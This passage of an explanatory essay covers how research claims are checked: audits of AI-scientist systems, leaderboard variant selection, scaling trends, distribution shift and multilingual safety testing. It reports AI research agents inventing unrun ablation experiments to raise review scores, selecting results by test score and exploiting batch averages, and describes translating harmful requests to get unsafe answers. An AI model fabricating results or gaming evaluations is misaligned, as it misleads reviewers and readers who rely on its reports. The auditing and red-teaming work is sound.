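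The researchers also inserted some of the faults by hand, because the two systems rarely or never leaked test data or misused measures on their own. For leakage, they edited the logs to match. Leakage showed the largest gain in accuracy, from 45.5% to 80%, but a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Selection by test score is probably a better guide, because both systems did it unprompted. The model caught 32% of those cases from the paper alone and 67% with the records. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every paper that an AI system produces.

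### Experiments that nobody ran

The rates for these two systems are out of date because both ran on language models from 2025 or earlier. Newer systems use much stronger coding agents. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes one that tries to improve a published method, starting from the paper and its code. The system uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to edit programs spread over many files, which earlier systems could not handle.

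They produced 18 papers, chose the three that seemed best, and checked each against its code and results. None cited a non-existent work or used a method that leaked test data. But in two of the three, the system described additional experiments it had never run, despite instructions not to. The main results were real, but the invented experiments were in secondary analyses, which reviewers tend to read less carefully.

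This is the reverse of selective reporting. A reader who counts the conditions in such a paper will overestimate its coverage.

Miyai and colleagues traced many of the invented results to the review stage. When an AI reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters), the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. Telling the agent not to invent results helped less than giving it a full, well-organised summary of the real ones. For one of the three topics, they found that papers with higher review scores than the one they chose contained more false numbers and claims, which an AI reviewer cannot detect from the text alone.

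Code can reveal a fault even when every reported number is real. One task was to tell images of familiar classes from images of unfamiliar ones. The standard program for this task processes images in batches, each containing only one of the two kinds. The system repeatedly raised its method's accuracy by adjusting each image's score with averages over its batch. Those averages carried information about which kind of image the batch held, so the gain would vanish in real use. The log would show a real gain, and only someone who knew the field and read the code would see the problem.

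Newer systems still search for a favourable result. Jr. AI Scientist makes up to 50 attempts to improve its method and stops when one beats the published baseline. If each attempt had a 5% chance of beating the baseline by luck, at least one of 50 would succeed 92% of the time. The log records the number of attempts, which a reader needs to judge a small improvement.

### Tracing each claim to a run

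A more recent approach is to design the system so that its records are easy to check. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents XCIENTIST, which links each claim to the sources, code and results behind it. Before each stage of an experiment, it writes a contract that lists the comparisons and files the stage must produce, and a separate checker inspects them.

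Wang and colleagues audited the system's claims in three research projects. A language-model judge checked whether the completed runs supported each claim about an experiment as worded, including its scope and certainty. It labeled each claim supported, contradicted, or, if records were missing, unverifiable. In a project on neural networks that solve heat equations, it labeled 37 of 40 claims supported and three unverifiable. In another project, it labeled 27 of 28 supported and one contradicted, and in the third, 65 of 69 supported and four unverifiable.

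The heat-equation project provides an example of a well-scoped claim. The final method had the lowest error on two benchmarks, but on the third its error was 0.151, compared with 0.007 for the best existing method. In its conclusions, the system reported the benchmarks separately and did not claim a general improvement.

The team that built XCIENTIST, based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, audited it along with three rival systems, including The AI Scientist v2. In every comparison, the rival had a higher share of contradicted or unverifiable claims. Most of the difference came from missing records. XCIENTIST keeps the kind of records the audit looks for, so the comparison partly measures how each system stores its files. The team also judged each system on its own claims, which may have differed in difficulty.

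In a follow-up, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, searched more widely for evidence on the 198 judgements that the first audit had left open, some of which concerned sources or code. For the rival systems, it found support in 113 of 172 cases and a contradiction in 34, and could not settle 25. Most of the claims that the first audit could not verify were therefore supported, but about one in five was contradicted by the evidence. People then reviewed 20 selected judgements and changed six, five of them because they had found records that the automated audit lacked.

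### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Selection can also happen before a result appears in any paper. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rank on a public leaderboard, and developers cite these rankings when they release a model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large developers could test several private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. They did this partly by collecting comparisons from the site and asking the anonymous models which company had made them, an imperfect method because models sometimes answer incorrectly. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which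 also had models on the leaderboard.

If 27 variants are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of ten points, choosing the best score will overstate that variant's performance by about 20 points on average. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the top variant's lead will be genuine.

The leaderboard's operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to every developer, and that the simulations in the paper were unrealistic. They also argued that developers may reasonably release their best variant, and that new votes after release correct a score that was high by luck. New votes do correct for luck if there are enough of them and the public model is the variant that was tested. But readers can't learn from those votes how many variants the developer tried, which matters to anyone who takes the score as typical of the developer's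 models.

### Missing, confidential and costly records

A log contains only what somebody set it to record. A researcher can try an idea on another computer, and a run that crashed may leave no result. The absence of a Finnish run from the log is therefore weaker evidence than its presence. Authors can also alter a log they control, as Luo and colleagues did when they planted faults in their test projects. A record that an outside service writes and dates at the time is harder to change, which is the main advantage of a public registry.

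Plans have a similar weakness when a study has several. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. A researcher with three plans to choose from can usually find one that matches the results.

Many records are confidential. Trial data can identify patients, and a company's logs can reveal how it trains its models. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can read these records on the public's behalf, but readers must then trust the auditor. AI companies also decide how much an auditor sees.

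The time needed for reading is another obstacle. At one to seven hours per trial, checking COMPare's 67 trials once would take between 67 and 469 hours. A language model reads faster, but somebody has to examine what it flags. In the example of 1,000 papers, spending an hour on each of the 348 flagged papers would find 78 faulty ones and miss 22 others.

Starting from a claim takes less work than starting from the log. A reviewer can pick the two or three results on which a paper's conclusion depends, then ask for the run that produced each one and every other run that used the same dataset or measure. A dropped condition is likely to be among these runs, and the authors can explain why they left it out.

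## Repeating the result at a larger scale

A scale check repeats or extrapolates a result with a larger model, dataset, population or task. Researchers use it to find out what would happen at a size nobody has tried, which even a complete log of a team's runs can't show. Results on small models can lead researchers to choose a method that does worse on large models or reject one that would do better.

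### Two curves that cross

Suppose a team compares two ways of training language models, A and B, by their loss (prediction error, so lower is better). For a model with N parameters, the losses are

A: 2 + 10N^(−0.20)

B: 2 + 30N^(−0.25).

Both losses fall towards a floor of 2 as the models grow. B starts further above the floor but approaches it faster.

| Parameters | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better method |
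|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.251 | 2.300 | A, by 0.049 |
| 300 million | 2.202 | 2.228 | A, by 0.026 |
| 1 billion | 2.158 | 2.169 | A, by 0.010 |
| 10 billion | 2.100 | 2.095 | B, by 0.005 |
| 100 billion | 2.063 | 2.053 | B, by 0.010 |

The curves cross where 10N^(−0.20) = 30N^(−0.25). This simplifies to N^0.05 = 3, so N is 3^20, or about 3.5 billion parameters. Small gaps between the curves correspond to large differences in model size. At 100 million parameters, B would need a model about twice as large to match A. At 100 billion, A would need one about 2.3 times as large to match B.

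If the team stops at one billion parameters, it can truthfully report that A won at every size. A reader who sees only that sentence will expect A to win at 100 billion too, but the three gaps show that A lost about four fifths of its lead over a tenfold increase in size.

A reader should ask for results from at least four sizes. Each method's curve has three unknowns (the floor, the multiplier and the exponent), so three sizes are just enough to fit it, and checking the fit takes at least one more. The team should also have tuned both methods equally well at each size.

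The fitted trend needs a margin of error, because small errors grow quickly outside the tested range. Suppose the reader knows the floor and estimates the crossing from the runs at 100 million and one billion. If the measured loss of B at one billion is 0.005 too high, the estimated crossing moves from 3.5 billion to about 12 billion. If it is 0.005 too low, the crossing moves to 1.7 billion. The floor is also uncertain in practice, and an error of 0.01 in either floor could eliminate B's predicted lead at 100 billion.

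The best evidence is a larger run that the team kept out of the fit. The team predicts the result, trains the model, and compares the prediction with the actual result. At ten billion parameters, B's predicted lead is only 0.005, so if repeated runs vary by that much, one run of each method wouldn't show whether B is better.

### The case for small experiments

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that small tests can work. Earlier researchers had found that trends fitted to models with under 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues blame poorly chosen hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model.

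They fitted a standard formula for loss,

loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ,

where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data and ε is the floor. They used models with 4 to 34 million parameters for the fit, models with 67 to 134 million to validate it, and models with 268 million for a final test.

With four combinations of settings at each size, no trend appeared. With 16, the results were too noisy to fit, and with 64, the trend was clear but extrapolated poorly. The curve was accurate only with 256 combinations. Other choices mattered less. For example, all six ways of counting parameters gave a reasonable curve, though researchers have long argued about which parameters to count.

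Small models need this much tuning because fewer settings work well for them. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character (another measure of loss) of the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team picking settings at random would need 37 tries with the smaller model for a 95% chance of finding one that good, but 10 with the larger.

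Lourie and colleagues also give a formula for how quickly tuning reduces error. After M random tries, the expected remaining error is proportional to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly how many of them matter near the best settings. If γ is four, halving the error takes four times as many tries. If γ is one, about its value in their larger models, halving the error takes only 1.4 times as many.

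The extra tries are practical because small runs take so little compute. If the data grows in proportion to the parameters, one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

Lourie and colleagues tried the approach on an old question about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The question was whether to put normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range, before or after each main processing step. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". Lourie's team trained about 1,500 small models for roughly the price of training five models with a billion parameters each. The "before" design had lower loss across the sizes they tested and was easier to tune.

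The extrapolation was less clear. When they gave each design its own floor, the curves predicted that "after" would eventually overtake "before" beyond the tested range. When they made the designs share a floor, "before" stayed ahead. They favoured "before" partly for the sensible reason that a fitted curve is most reliable near its data. But they also knew which answer the field had reached, and a team that didn't might have read the same curves differently.

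The paper reports this weakness. Separate fits, each to 128 runs, agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because their estimates of the floor differed. The successful test used a model with 268 million parameters, eight times as many as the largest model in the fit, whereas going from one billion to 100 billion would be a hundredfold increase.

The method also requires the training data to stay the same. With fixed data, models that have equal loss tend to have equal abilities, so a researcher can choose the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute. If the data changes, equal loss no longer implies similar ability, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that small experiments then have limited power to predict large outcomes. Even with fixed data, scores on particular tasks are harder to predict than loss. They cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of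 tasks scaled reliably. Their evidence therefore supports small tests of a new network design much better than it supports small tests of a new dataset or claims that a method will make large models better at medicine.

### Optimizers whose lead shrank

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The usual choice is AdamW, but many papers have claimed that a new optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) carefully tuned AdamW and ten of its rivals, then compared them.

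They found that many of the earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW, much as the fluid-simulation papers had used weak baselines. Several papers had copied their settings from a published recipe, and changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW train a model with 100 million parameters up to twice as fast.

Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeating until nothing helped. They then worked out how much training data AdamW would need to reach the same loss as each rival. A speed-up of 1.4 means AdamW would need 1.4 times as much data as the rival.

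| Model size | Speed-up of the best optimizers over AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million parameters | up to 1.4 times |
| 300 and 520 million | about 1.3 times |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 times |

The remaining advantage at 1.2 billion parameters may have little practical value. The fastest optimizers multiply whole matrices, which can add up to 10% overhead to each training step even in a good implementation. That overhead could cancel a 1.1-fold saving in data. The lower loss didn't produce better test scores either. With the most training data, AdamW averaged 67.15 on ten benchmarks, and Muon, one of the leading rivals, averaged 66.98.

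The figure for the largest models is also the least certain, because tuning every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings from the smaller models. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search at one amount of data, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. They report no such check for Muon, so its predicted settings could have been worse and made its advantage look smaller. Lourie and colleagues' finding that larger models are less sensitive to their settings makes this less likely.

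At a given model size, the speed-up of the leading rivals grew with more data, which was the opposite of the effect of more parameters. Muon was the best optimizer at up to four times the standard amount of data (the standard is about 20 tokens per parameter), but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. If an author says that a method "holds at scale", a reader needs to know whether that means bigger models or more data.

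Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to 16 runs and extended them to seven billion parameters, about six times the size of their largest model. The curves predict that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at that size. They did not test this prediction, and a small predicted difference so far beyond the data could easily be wrong. They mention that the developers of Kimi K2, a production model, used a variant of Muon. That shows the optimizer can train a large model, but not that it beat a well-tuned AdamW.

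A second comparison from the same year, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), found that optimizers that use only the sign of each adjustment also lost their advantage on larger models. They had beaten AdamW on small models when each training step processed a large enough batch of text. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS clearly performed best. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found Muon well ahead of MARS. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, which was much smaller in the benchmarking paper's most thorough tuning experiments. A reader choosing an optimizer therefore has to match the batch size as well as the model size.

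### Trends that turned around

An older example comes from *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), which describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11, after checking each trend on private models that the contestants couldn't use.

In one winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a typo. Small models usually copied the typo, while larger ones more often corrected it. In another, the prompt redefined a familiar symbol, for instance by setting π to 462, and larger models tended to keep using its usual meaning.

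*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) then tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computing as any model in the contest. As size increased, performance still got worse on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and improved throughout on one. The contest models had covered about five orders of magnitude in training computing, so even a trend over that range had failed to predict the results for a larger model.

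Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, and that small models can't do either one, medium-sized models do the distractor and score worse, and large models learn to ignore it. The researchers did not test this explanation. Their evidence for the upturns is also fairly weak, because they used only four sizes of PaLM, and in many cases the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

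When Wei and colleagues added a single worked example to the prompt, the trends with model size on the four remaining tasks also became U-shaped or flat. All of these models are old now, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the reversals are still a good reason to distrust a trend when the data stop just before the size of interest.

### Small reruns that seem to refute a claim

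If a researcher repeats a large study at a smaller scale and gets the opposite result, the original claim may still be right. In the invented example, someone who tested B only on models with up to a billion parameters would wrongly conclude that it never beats A.

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this error in 30 attempts by AI agents to reproduce well-known machine learning papers. The agents had small computing budgets, such as 18 hours on a laptop graphics chip for one paper. The instructions for that paper treated which method won as more important than the exact scores. That rule is reasonable if the order of the methods doesn't depend on size, but it would count a correct claim about B as failed.

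Yu and colleagues report that scale restrictions reversed the published conclusion in four of the 30 runs. Their notes on the individual runs support this only in part:

| Method | What the agent did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, which summarizes text | Trained from scratch on 50,000 examples instead of starting from the pretrained model | Scored 32% below BERT and 55% below BART, two rival models |
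| Vision Transformer, which classifies images | Trained on a small dataset without pretraining | Lost to older convolutional networks |
| SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images | Never ran the rival methods | Concluded only that SimCLR beat chance |
| U-Net, which marks out regions in images | Trained on limited data | A shallower version beat the full network |

The PEGASUS and Vision Transformer runs left out pretraining as well as most of the data, so they can't show which change caused the reversal. Pretraining was also part of the original claims. The Vision Transformer paper assumed pretraining on a large dataset, so a poor result without it doesn't contradict that paper's claim. The SimCLR run made no comparison that could have been reversed. U-Net is the clearest case, but it is a single run.

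The labels may also be too broad. The software that assigns failure types searches for phrases about a baseline outperforming the method or a result changing direction, but a programming mistake could lead to the same phrases. An agent would have to run the method at two or more sizes, with the rest of it unchanged, to show that size caused the failure.

Even so, the four runs are a useful warning that an agent can finish its experiment without an error message and report the reverse of the published ranking. A reader who sees only the agent's ranking could take it as a failed replication.

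### Confirming a claim at its cheapest

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks AI agents to reproduce results from 100 papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, avoids this problem through its choice of experiments. For each paper, the researchers pick the reported experiment that needs the fewest resources but still establishes the central claim. The agent must run the experiment itself and get the same number, within a set tolerance.

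One of the papers claims to improve the way image-and-text models adapt to new tasks. The result to reproduce is an accuracy of 79.42% on one set of satellite images, using one fairly small model and 16 training examples per class. An agent that reaches this figure has confirmed a real result and shown that the method can work, but not that it works with larger models or on the paper's other datasets.

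Using the smallest experiment that supports a claim as the target protects a correct claim about large models, because the target can't be too small to show the effect. If a paper said that B beats A on large models, and its smallest supporting experiment used ten billion parameters, that experiment would be the target. But if a paper said that A beats B on "language models", the target would be the comparison at 100 million parameters, where A's lead is largest. An agent could reproduce that comparison perfectly even though the broad claim is false.

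Computing time also limits which claims the benchmark can include. Salunkhe and colleagues allow at most 96 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so at 20 tokens per parameter and 400 trillion operations per second, 96 hours is enough to train one model with about a billion parameters. An agent couldn't train a model near the crossing at 3.5 billion parameters. It could test a larger model only if the original researchers had released the trained parameters.

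The agents' success rates don't measure how many papers are right. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that had released code, data and trained models, and the best rate for papers without code was 15%. Failed attempts used 29% of their computing allowance on average, so the size of the experiment was not why most agents stopped. The researchers did not have people reproduce the papers on the same machines, so it is hard to tell an agent's mistake from a fault in the paper. They also left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, and stronger agents might do better.

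RECLAIM could test whether results hold at a larger scale by giving each paper a second target at the largest size the budget allows. Success at both sizes would support a trend, and failure at only the larger size would show researchers where to investigate.

### Predicting what happens in a larger population

Scale can also mean the number of participants. In simulated societies where language models play the people, a rule that keeps a group of ten cooperative may fail in a group of a thousand. *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes an attempt to predict such failures before running the larger groups.

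They write the effect of a social mechanism in a population of N as

E(N) = Σ qⱼ(N) Δⱼ(N) + interactions.

Each j is a route by which information reaches a decision. The term qⱼ is how often information arrives by that route, and Δⱼ is how much it changes the decision when it does. Researchers can often calculate qⱼ from the program's rules. For language models, they have to measure Δⱼ by asking a model to make one decision at a time. If they don't know all the terms, they don't predict the total.

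If a cheated agent tells four others, the gossip reaches everyone else in a group of five but fewer than one in a thousand in a group of 5,000. In Wu and Xiao's simulation, which used fixed rules, agents had relevant gossip for 75% of decisions in the smallest population but 1.3% in one 100 times larger, where the punishment of cheats almost vanished. When a public record replaced gossip, agents had the information for about 93% of decisions at every population size, and the punishment continued. The agents responded to information in the same way throughout, but gossip reached them less often in larger populations.

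The theory also predicts that the population at which gossip fails is proportional to the number of people each message reaches multiplied by how long the message lasts. If so, plotting that population against that product on logarithmic scales should give a slope of 1. The first registered test gave 0.245 and failed. Wu and Xiao then removed a limit on the agents' memory, changed how they measured the point of failure, registered the new design, and got a slope of 1.00. The second result supports the theory when memory is unlimited. Because they made both changes at once, it doesn't show whether the memory limit or the original measurement caused the first failure.

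Other predictions had mixed results. Wu and Xiao forecast the outcomes of someone else's public simulation program, and all 20 values matched. The program always gives the same output for the same input, so the match mainly confirms that they calculated correctly. For another published model, they predicted the right kind of decline but put the turning point too low by a factor of two to two and a half.

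The paper also reports predictions filed for two language models from different developers. Each model read that a partner belonged to a population of 8, 40, 200 or 1,000, and that three participants had reported the partner's bad behaviour. One model's responses changed gradually with the stated population, as predicted. The other model's responses were predicted to stay flat, but that prediction failed every criterion. In both tests the population was only a number in the prompt, so neither tested a society of 1,000 language models. The largest language-model society described in detail had 64 agents, and gossip didn't reach any of its 945 decisions.

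Wu and Xiao logged their predictions internally rather than with an outside service, so readers have to trust the dates. Recording them still helped, because the paper reports the failed prediction, which narrows the claim. An approximate forecast can also save money. If a team expects a mechanism to fail at around 200 agents and knows such estimates can be off by a factor of two or three, it can run populations of 50 and 1,000 first and skip most of the sizes in between.

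## Repeating the result under changed conditions

Even if a model's size doesn't change, it can be used on cases that its testers never tried. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads patients' records and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer tested the program in other hospitals, and distribution shift could make it do worse in this one in several ways.

The inputs may change. This hospital may treat more elderly patients or run different laboratory tests, so the program receives unfamiliar records, though the relationship between a record and its correct answer stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If x is the input and y is the correct answer, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not.

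In label shift, P(y) changes instead, so some answers become more or less common. Say the program catches 33% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 17% of the others. If 20% of patients have sepsis, about a third of its warnings are right. If 7% have it, only about one in eight is right, even though the program works as before.

In concept shift, the relation between input and answer, P(y|x), changes. A program may have learned that an order for a certain blood test signals sepsis. If doctors at another hospital order that test for everyone, a record with the same order no longer suggests sepsis.

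### A high average and a failing group

Suppose a language model answers 855 of 900 English questions correctly (95%) and 50 of 100 Finnish ones (50%), for an overall score of 90.5%. If an update raises English to 97% and lowers Finnish to 40%, the overall score rises to 91.3%, so a reader who sees only the average could think the model has improved in both languages.

The average also depends on the mix of languages. If half of the real users write in Finnish, the original model's accuracy for them all is

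0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%.

This correction, called reweighting, needs no new tests. It works if the shares are right and the test questions in each language resemble the ones users ask. It can't correct for concept shift, such as a change in the law that alters the correct answers, because the measured accuracy for each language is then out of date.

Reweighting also needs test cases from every group. With 100 Finnish questions, the 95% margin of error on the overall accuracy of 72.5% is about five percentage points. With only ten Finnish questions, five of them answered correctly, the margin would be about 15 points. With no Finnish questions, the overall accuracy could be anything from 47.5% to 97.5%, and no choice of weights would narrow that range.

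*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a well-known medical case of a missing group. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. After hospitals had used the devices for decades, a 2020 study found that they read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

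### Changing the details of a simple problem

Testers can also create a shift deliberately by changing details that shouldn't matter in a problem. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a family puzzle. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

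The same team's *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists the four variations:

| Variation | Brothers | Sisters | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4 was right almost every time on variation 4 and almost never on variation 3. Each variation was run 60 times, so chance would move a score near 50% by only about 13 points in either direction. The gap also appeared under three different prompts, including one that told the model to think carefully. Averaged over all four variations, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer.

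As controls, Nezhurina and colleagues asked easier questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are. Even models that had scored close to zero on the original puzzle were right nearly every time, so they could parse the sentence, follow the family relations and add small numbers. They might still have had trouble combining these steps, but a fixed weakness of that kind should lower all four scores, and one of GPT-4's was nearly perfect.

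The variations differ in more than the numbers. Two mention the sisters first, and one has a single brother where the others have several. The experiment therefore shows that details irrelevant to the answer changed the score, but not which ones.

The paper also tests whether models do well because they have seen the puzzle before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the original almost perfectly but did badly on a similar, unpublished version with two named siblings, Alice and Bob. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on examples of the original puzzle, it went from near zero to near perfect on most of the variations but still failed the version with Alice and Bob. Leaked test questions could therefore produce this pattern, but it is less certain that they did so for Claude, because Anthropic released the model only about a month after the puzzle became public.

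Reasoning models did better, but most of their scores still swung widely. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on a version about male and female friends, compared with 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems. Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, scored above 70% with only small swings. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that models trained on the written reasoning of other models scored much higher than older models, but their scores swung in a similar way.

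The newest of these models date from early 2025. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that reasoning models from summer 2025 still failed on easy problems in counting, logic and travel planning, even when they could solve problems that needed the same logic but were described differently. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and concludes that they respond to how a problem looks rather than to what it requires. However, all nine models in that experiment ran with extended reasoning off, so the result may not hold with it on. Both papers also use different tasks from the family puzzle, so neither can show whether the swings on that puzzle persist in current models.

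An average over variations can hide the effect. In *MERGE* (2025), a test of whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, accuracy on reworded problems was close to accuracy on the originals. The weakness appeared only when the researchers counted how many versions of each problem a model got right. For example, a model that averages 80% on 100 problems with five versions each has made 100 mistakes. It may have failed all five versions of 20 problems, which would make it consistent on every problem, or one version of every problem, which would mean it solves none of them reliably.

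### A new test set and a new hospital

A tester can also collect new cases. This is a good check on a famous benchmark, because researchers who have tuned their models on it for years may have fitted them to its particular questions.

By 2019, researchers had done this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid annotators the original instructions.

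Every model did worse on the new images. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The researchers considered three causes: models fitted too closely to the old test, a difference between the old and new images, and chance. Chance could account for only about one point. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since researchers had had the longest to tune them, but these models tended to lose slightly less. The fitted relation was

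new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so an extra point on the old test went with slightly more than a point on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. That left the images. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidates, they recovered the original scores almost exactly.

Claims that one model beats another therefore held up well, but claims of a specific accuracy, such as 83%, did not. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained much of the drop. Recht's team had matched old and new images by how often annotators accepted the label. With only a few annotators per image, some unclear photographs got high acceptance rates by luck, which made the new set harder than intended. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

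For a medical program, the fresh cases can come from a hospital that had no part in building it. Epic, which sells hospital record software, had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63.

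At the alert level tested, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its warnings were right, so a doctor would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Part of the gap may come from timing. When the researchers also counted scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the result rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors may have ordered tests or antibiotics, which the model can use to predict sepsis. In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, so the Michigan figures describe an older version.

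A lower score on new cases is not enough to determine what caused the drop. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, examined a language model that searched biology abstracts for one kind of interaction between proteins. On its test set, 62.5% of the interactions it reported were real. When experts checked 30 of its confident reports on new abstracts, only six (20%) were real.

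Researchers often blame such a drop on unfamiliar text, but Elangovan and colleagues object that almost any text counts as unfamiliar unless someone has first defined the population the model is for. They suspect the model had learned a shortcut, such as relying on how close together the protein names were. A simple program that used only such surface patterns imitated the model's answers well, with agreement of 0.73 on the test set and 0.85 on the new abstracts, but it matched the true answers less well, at 0.55.

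Label shift could also explain the fall in precision from 62.5% to 20%. About 12.5% of the protein pairs in the test set really interacted, and the share was probably much smaller in new abstracts chosen at random. If the model's error rates stayed the same, a fall in that share to about 2% would be enough to reduce precision by this much. This estimate is rough because the experts checked only confident reports, but it shows why a tester should find out how common each answer is before looking for a fault in the model.

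### The same requests in other languages

Developers often test a model's safety by red-teaming, which means trying to provoke unsafe answers. Automated attackers now find more weaknesses than people do on standard benchmarks. Gaikwad argues that this result doesn't justify some readers' conclusion that human testers are dispensable. A benchmark fixes its list of harms in advance, and searching that list more thoroughly won't reveal harms missing from it.

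Gaikwad compares this with the early study of bank security. Cryptographers had spent years testing the mathematics behind cash machines, but a 1993 survey found that almost all the fraud exploited staff procedures and badly built systems. The people who later found new kinds of attack, such as reading a key from a device's power use, had backgrounds outside the original field.

Gaikwad's accompanying experiment is small. Gaikwad took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English benchmark, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered them, and another small model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad dropped 25 requests about copyright, leaving 75 in each language. No English answer was labelled unsafe, while each of the other languages had between five and eight unsafe answers, for a total of 35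 in 375 (9.3%).

Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 800 experiments. That calculation treats the 375 requests as separate, although they are the same 75 in five translations. Analyzing one language at a time avoids this problem. Tagalog had the fewest failures. Five requests got an unsafe answer in Tagalog and a safe one in English, and none did the reverse. If each of the five had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going this way would be 1 in 32. For the eight such requests in Swahili, it would be 1 in 256.

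Errors in translation and labelling are a bigger worry than chance. No Yoruba speaker checked the answers labelled unsafe in Yoruba, for example, and a labelling model may be less accurate in some languages than in others. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and doesn't claim that the individual percentages are reliable.

With those reservations, the result shows that one model's perfect score in English did not carry over to five other languages. The evidence for a wider claim about language models comes from other work that Gaikwad cites, including a study that reported up to 195% more safety failures in longer non-English conversations than in single English prompts. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024, so the experiment provides little evidence about newer models.

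The experiment doesn't test the main argument either. Every request came from HarmBench's list, so the experiment changed the language of the inputs but added no new harms. In a direct test, people in, say, Nigeria or Bangladesh would propose harms from their own setting, and researchers would check whether an automated attacker working from an English list finds them. Gaikwad says this comparison could refute the argument. The experiment does illustrate the division of labour that Gaikwad recommends, since a person decided which languages were missing and software then did the searching in about two hours on a laptop.

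### When a narrow sample is the better choice

Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026) show in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* that using a sample that resembles the whole population, the usual remedy for a narrow test, can lead to worse decisions when the trial is small enough.

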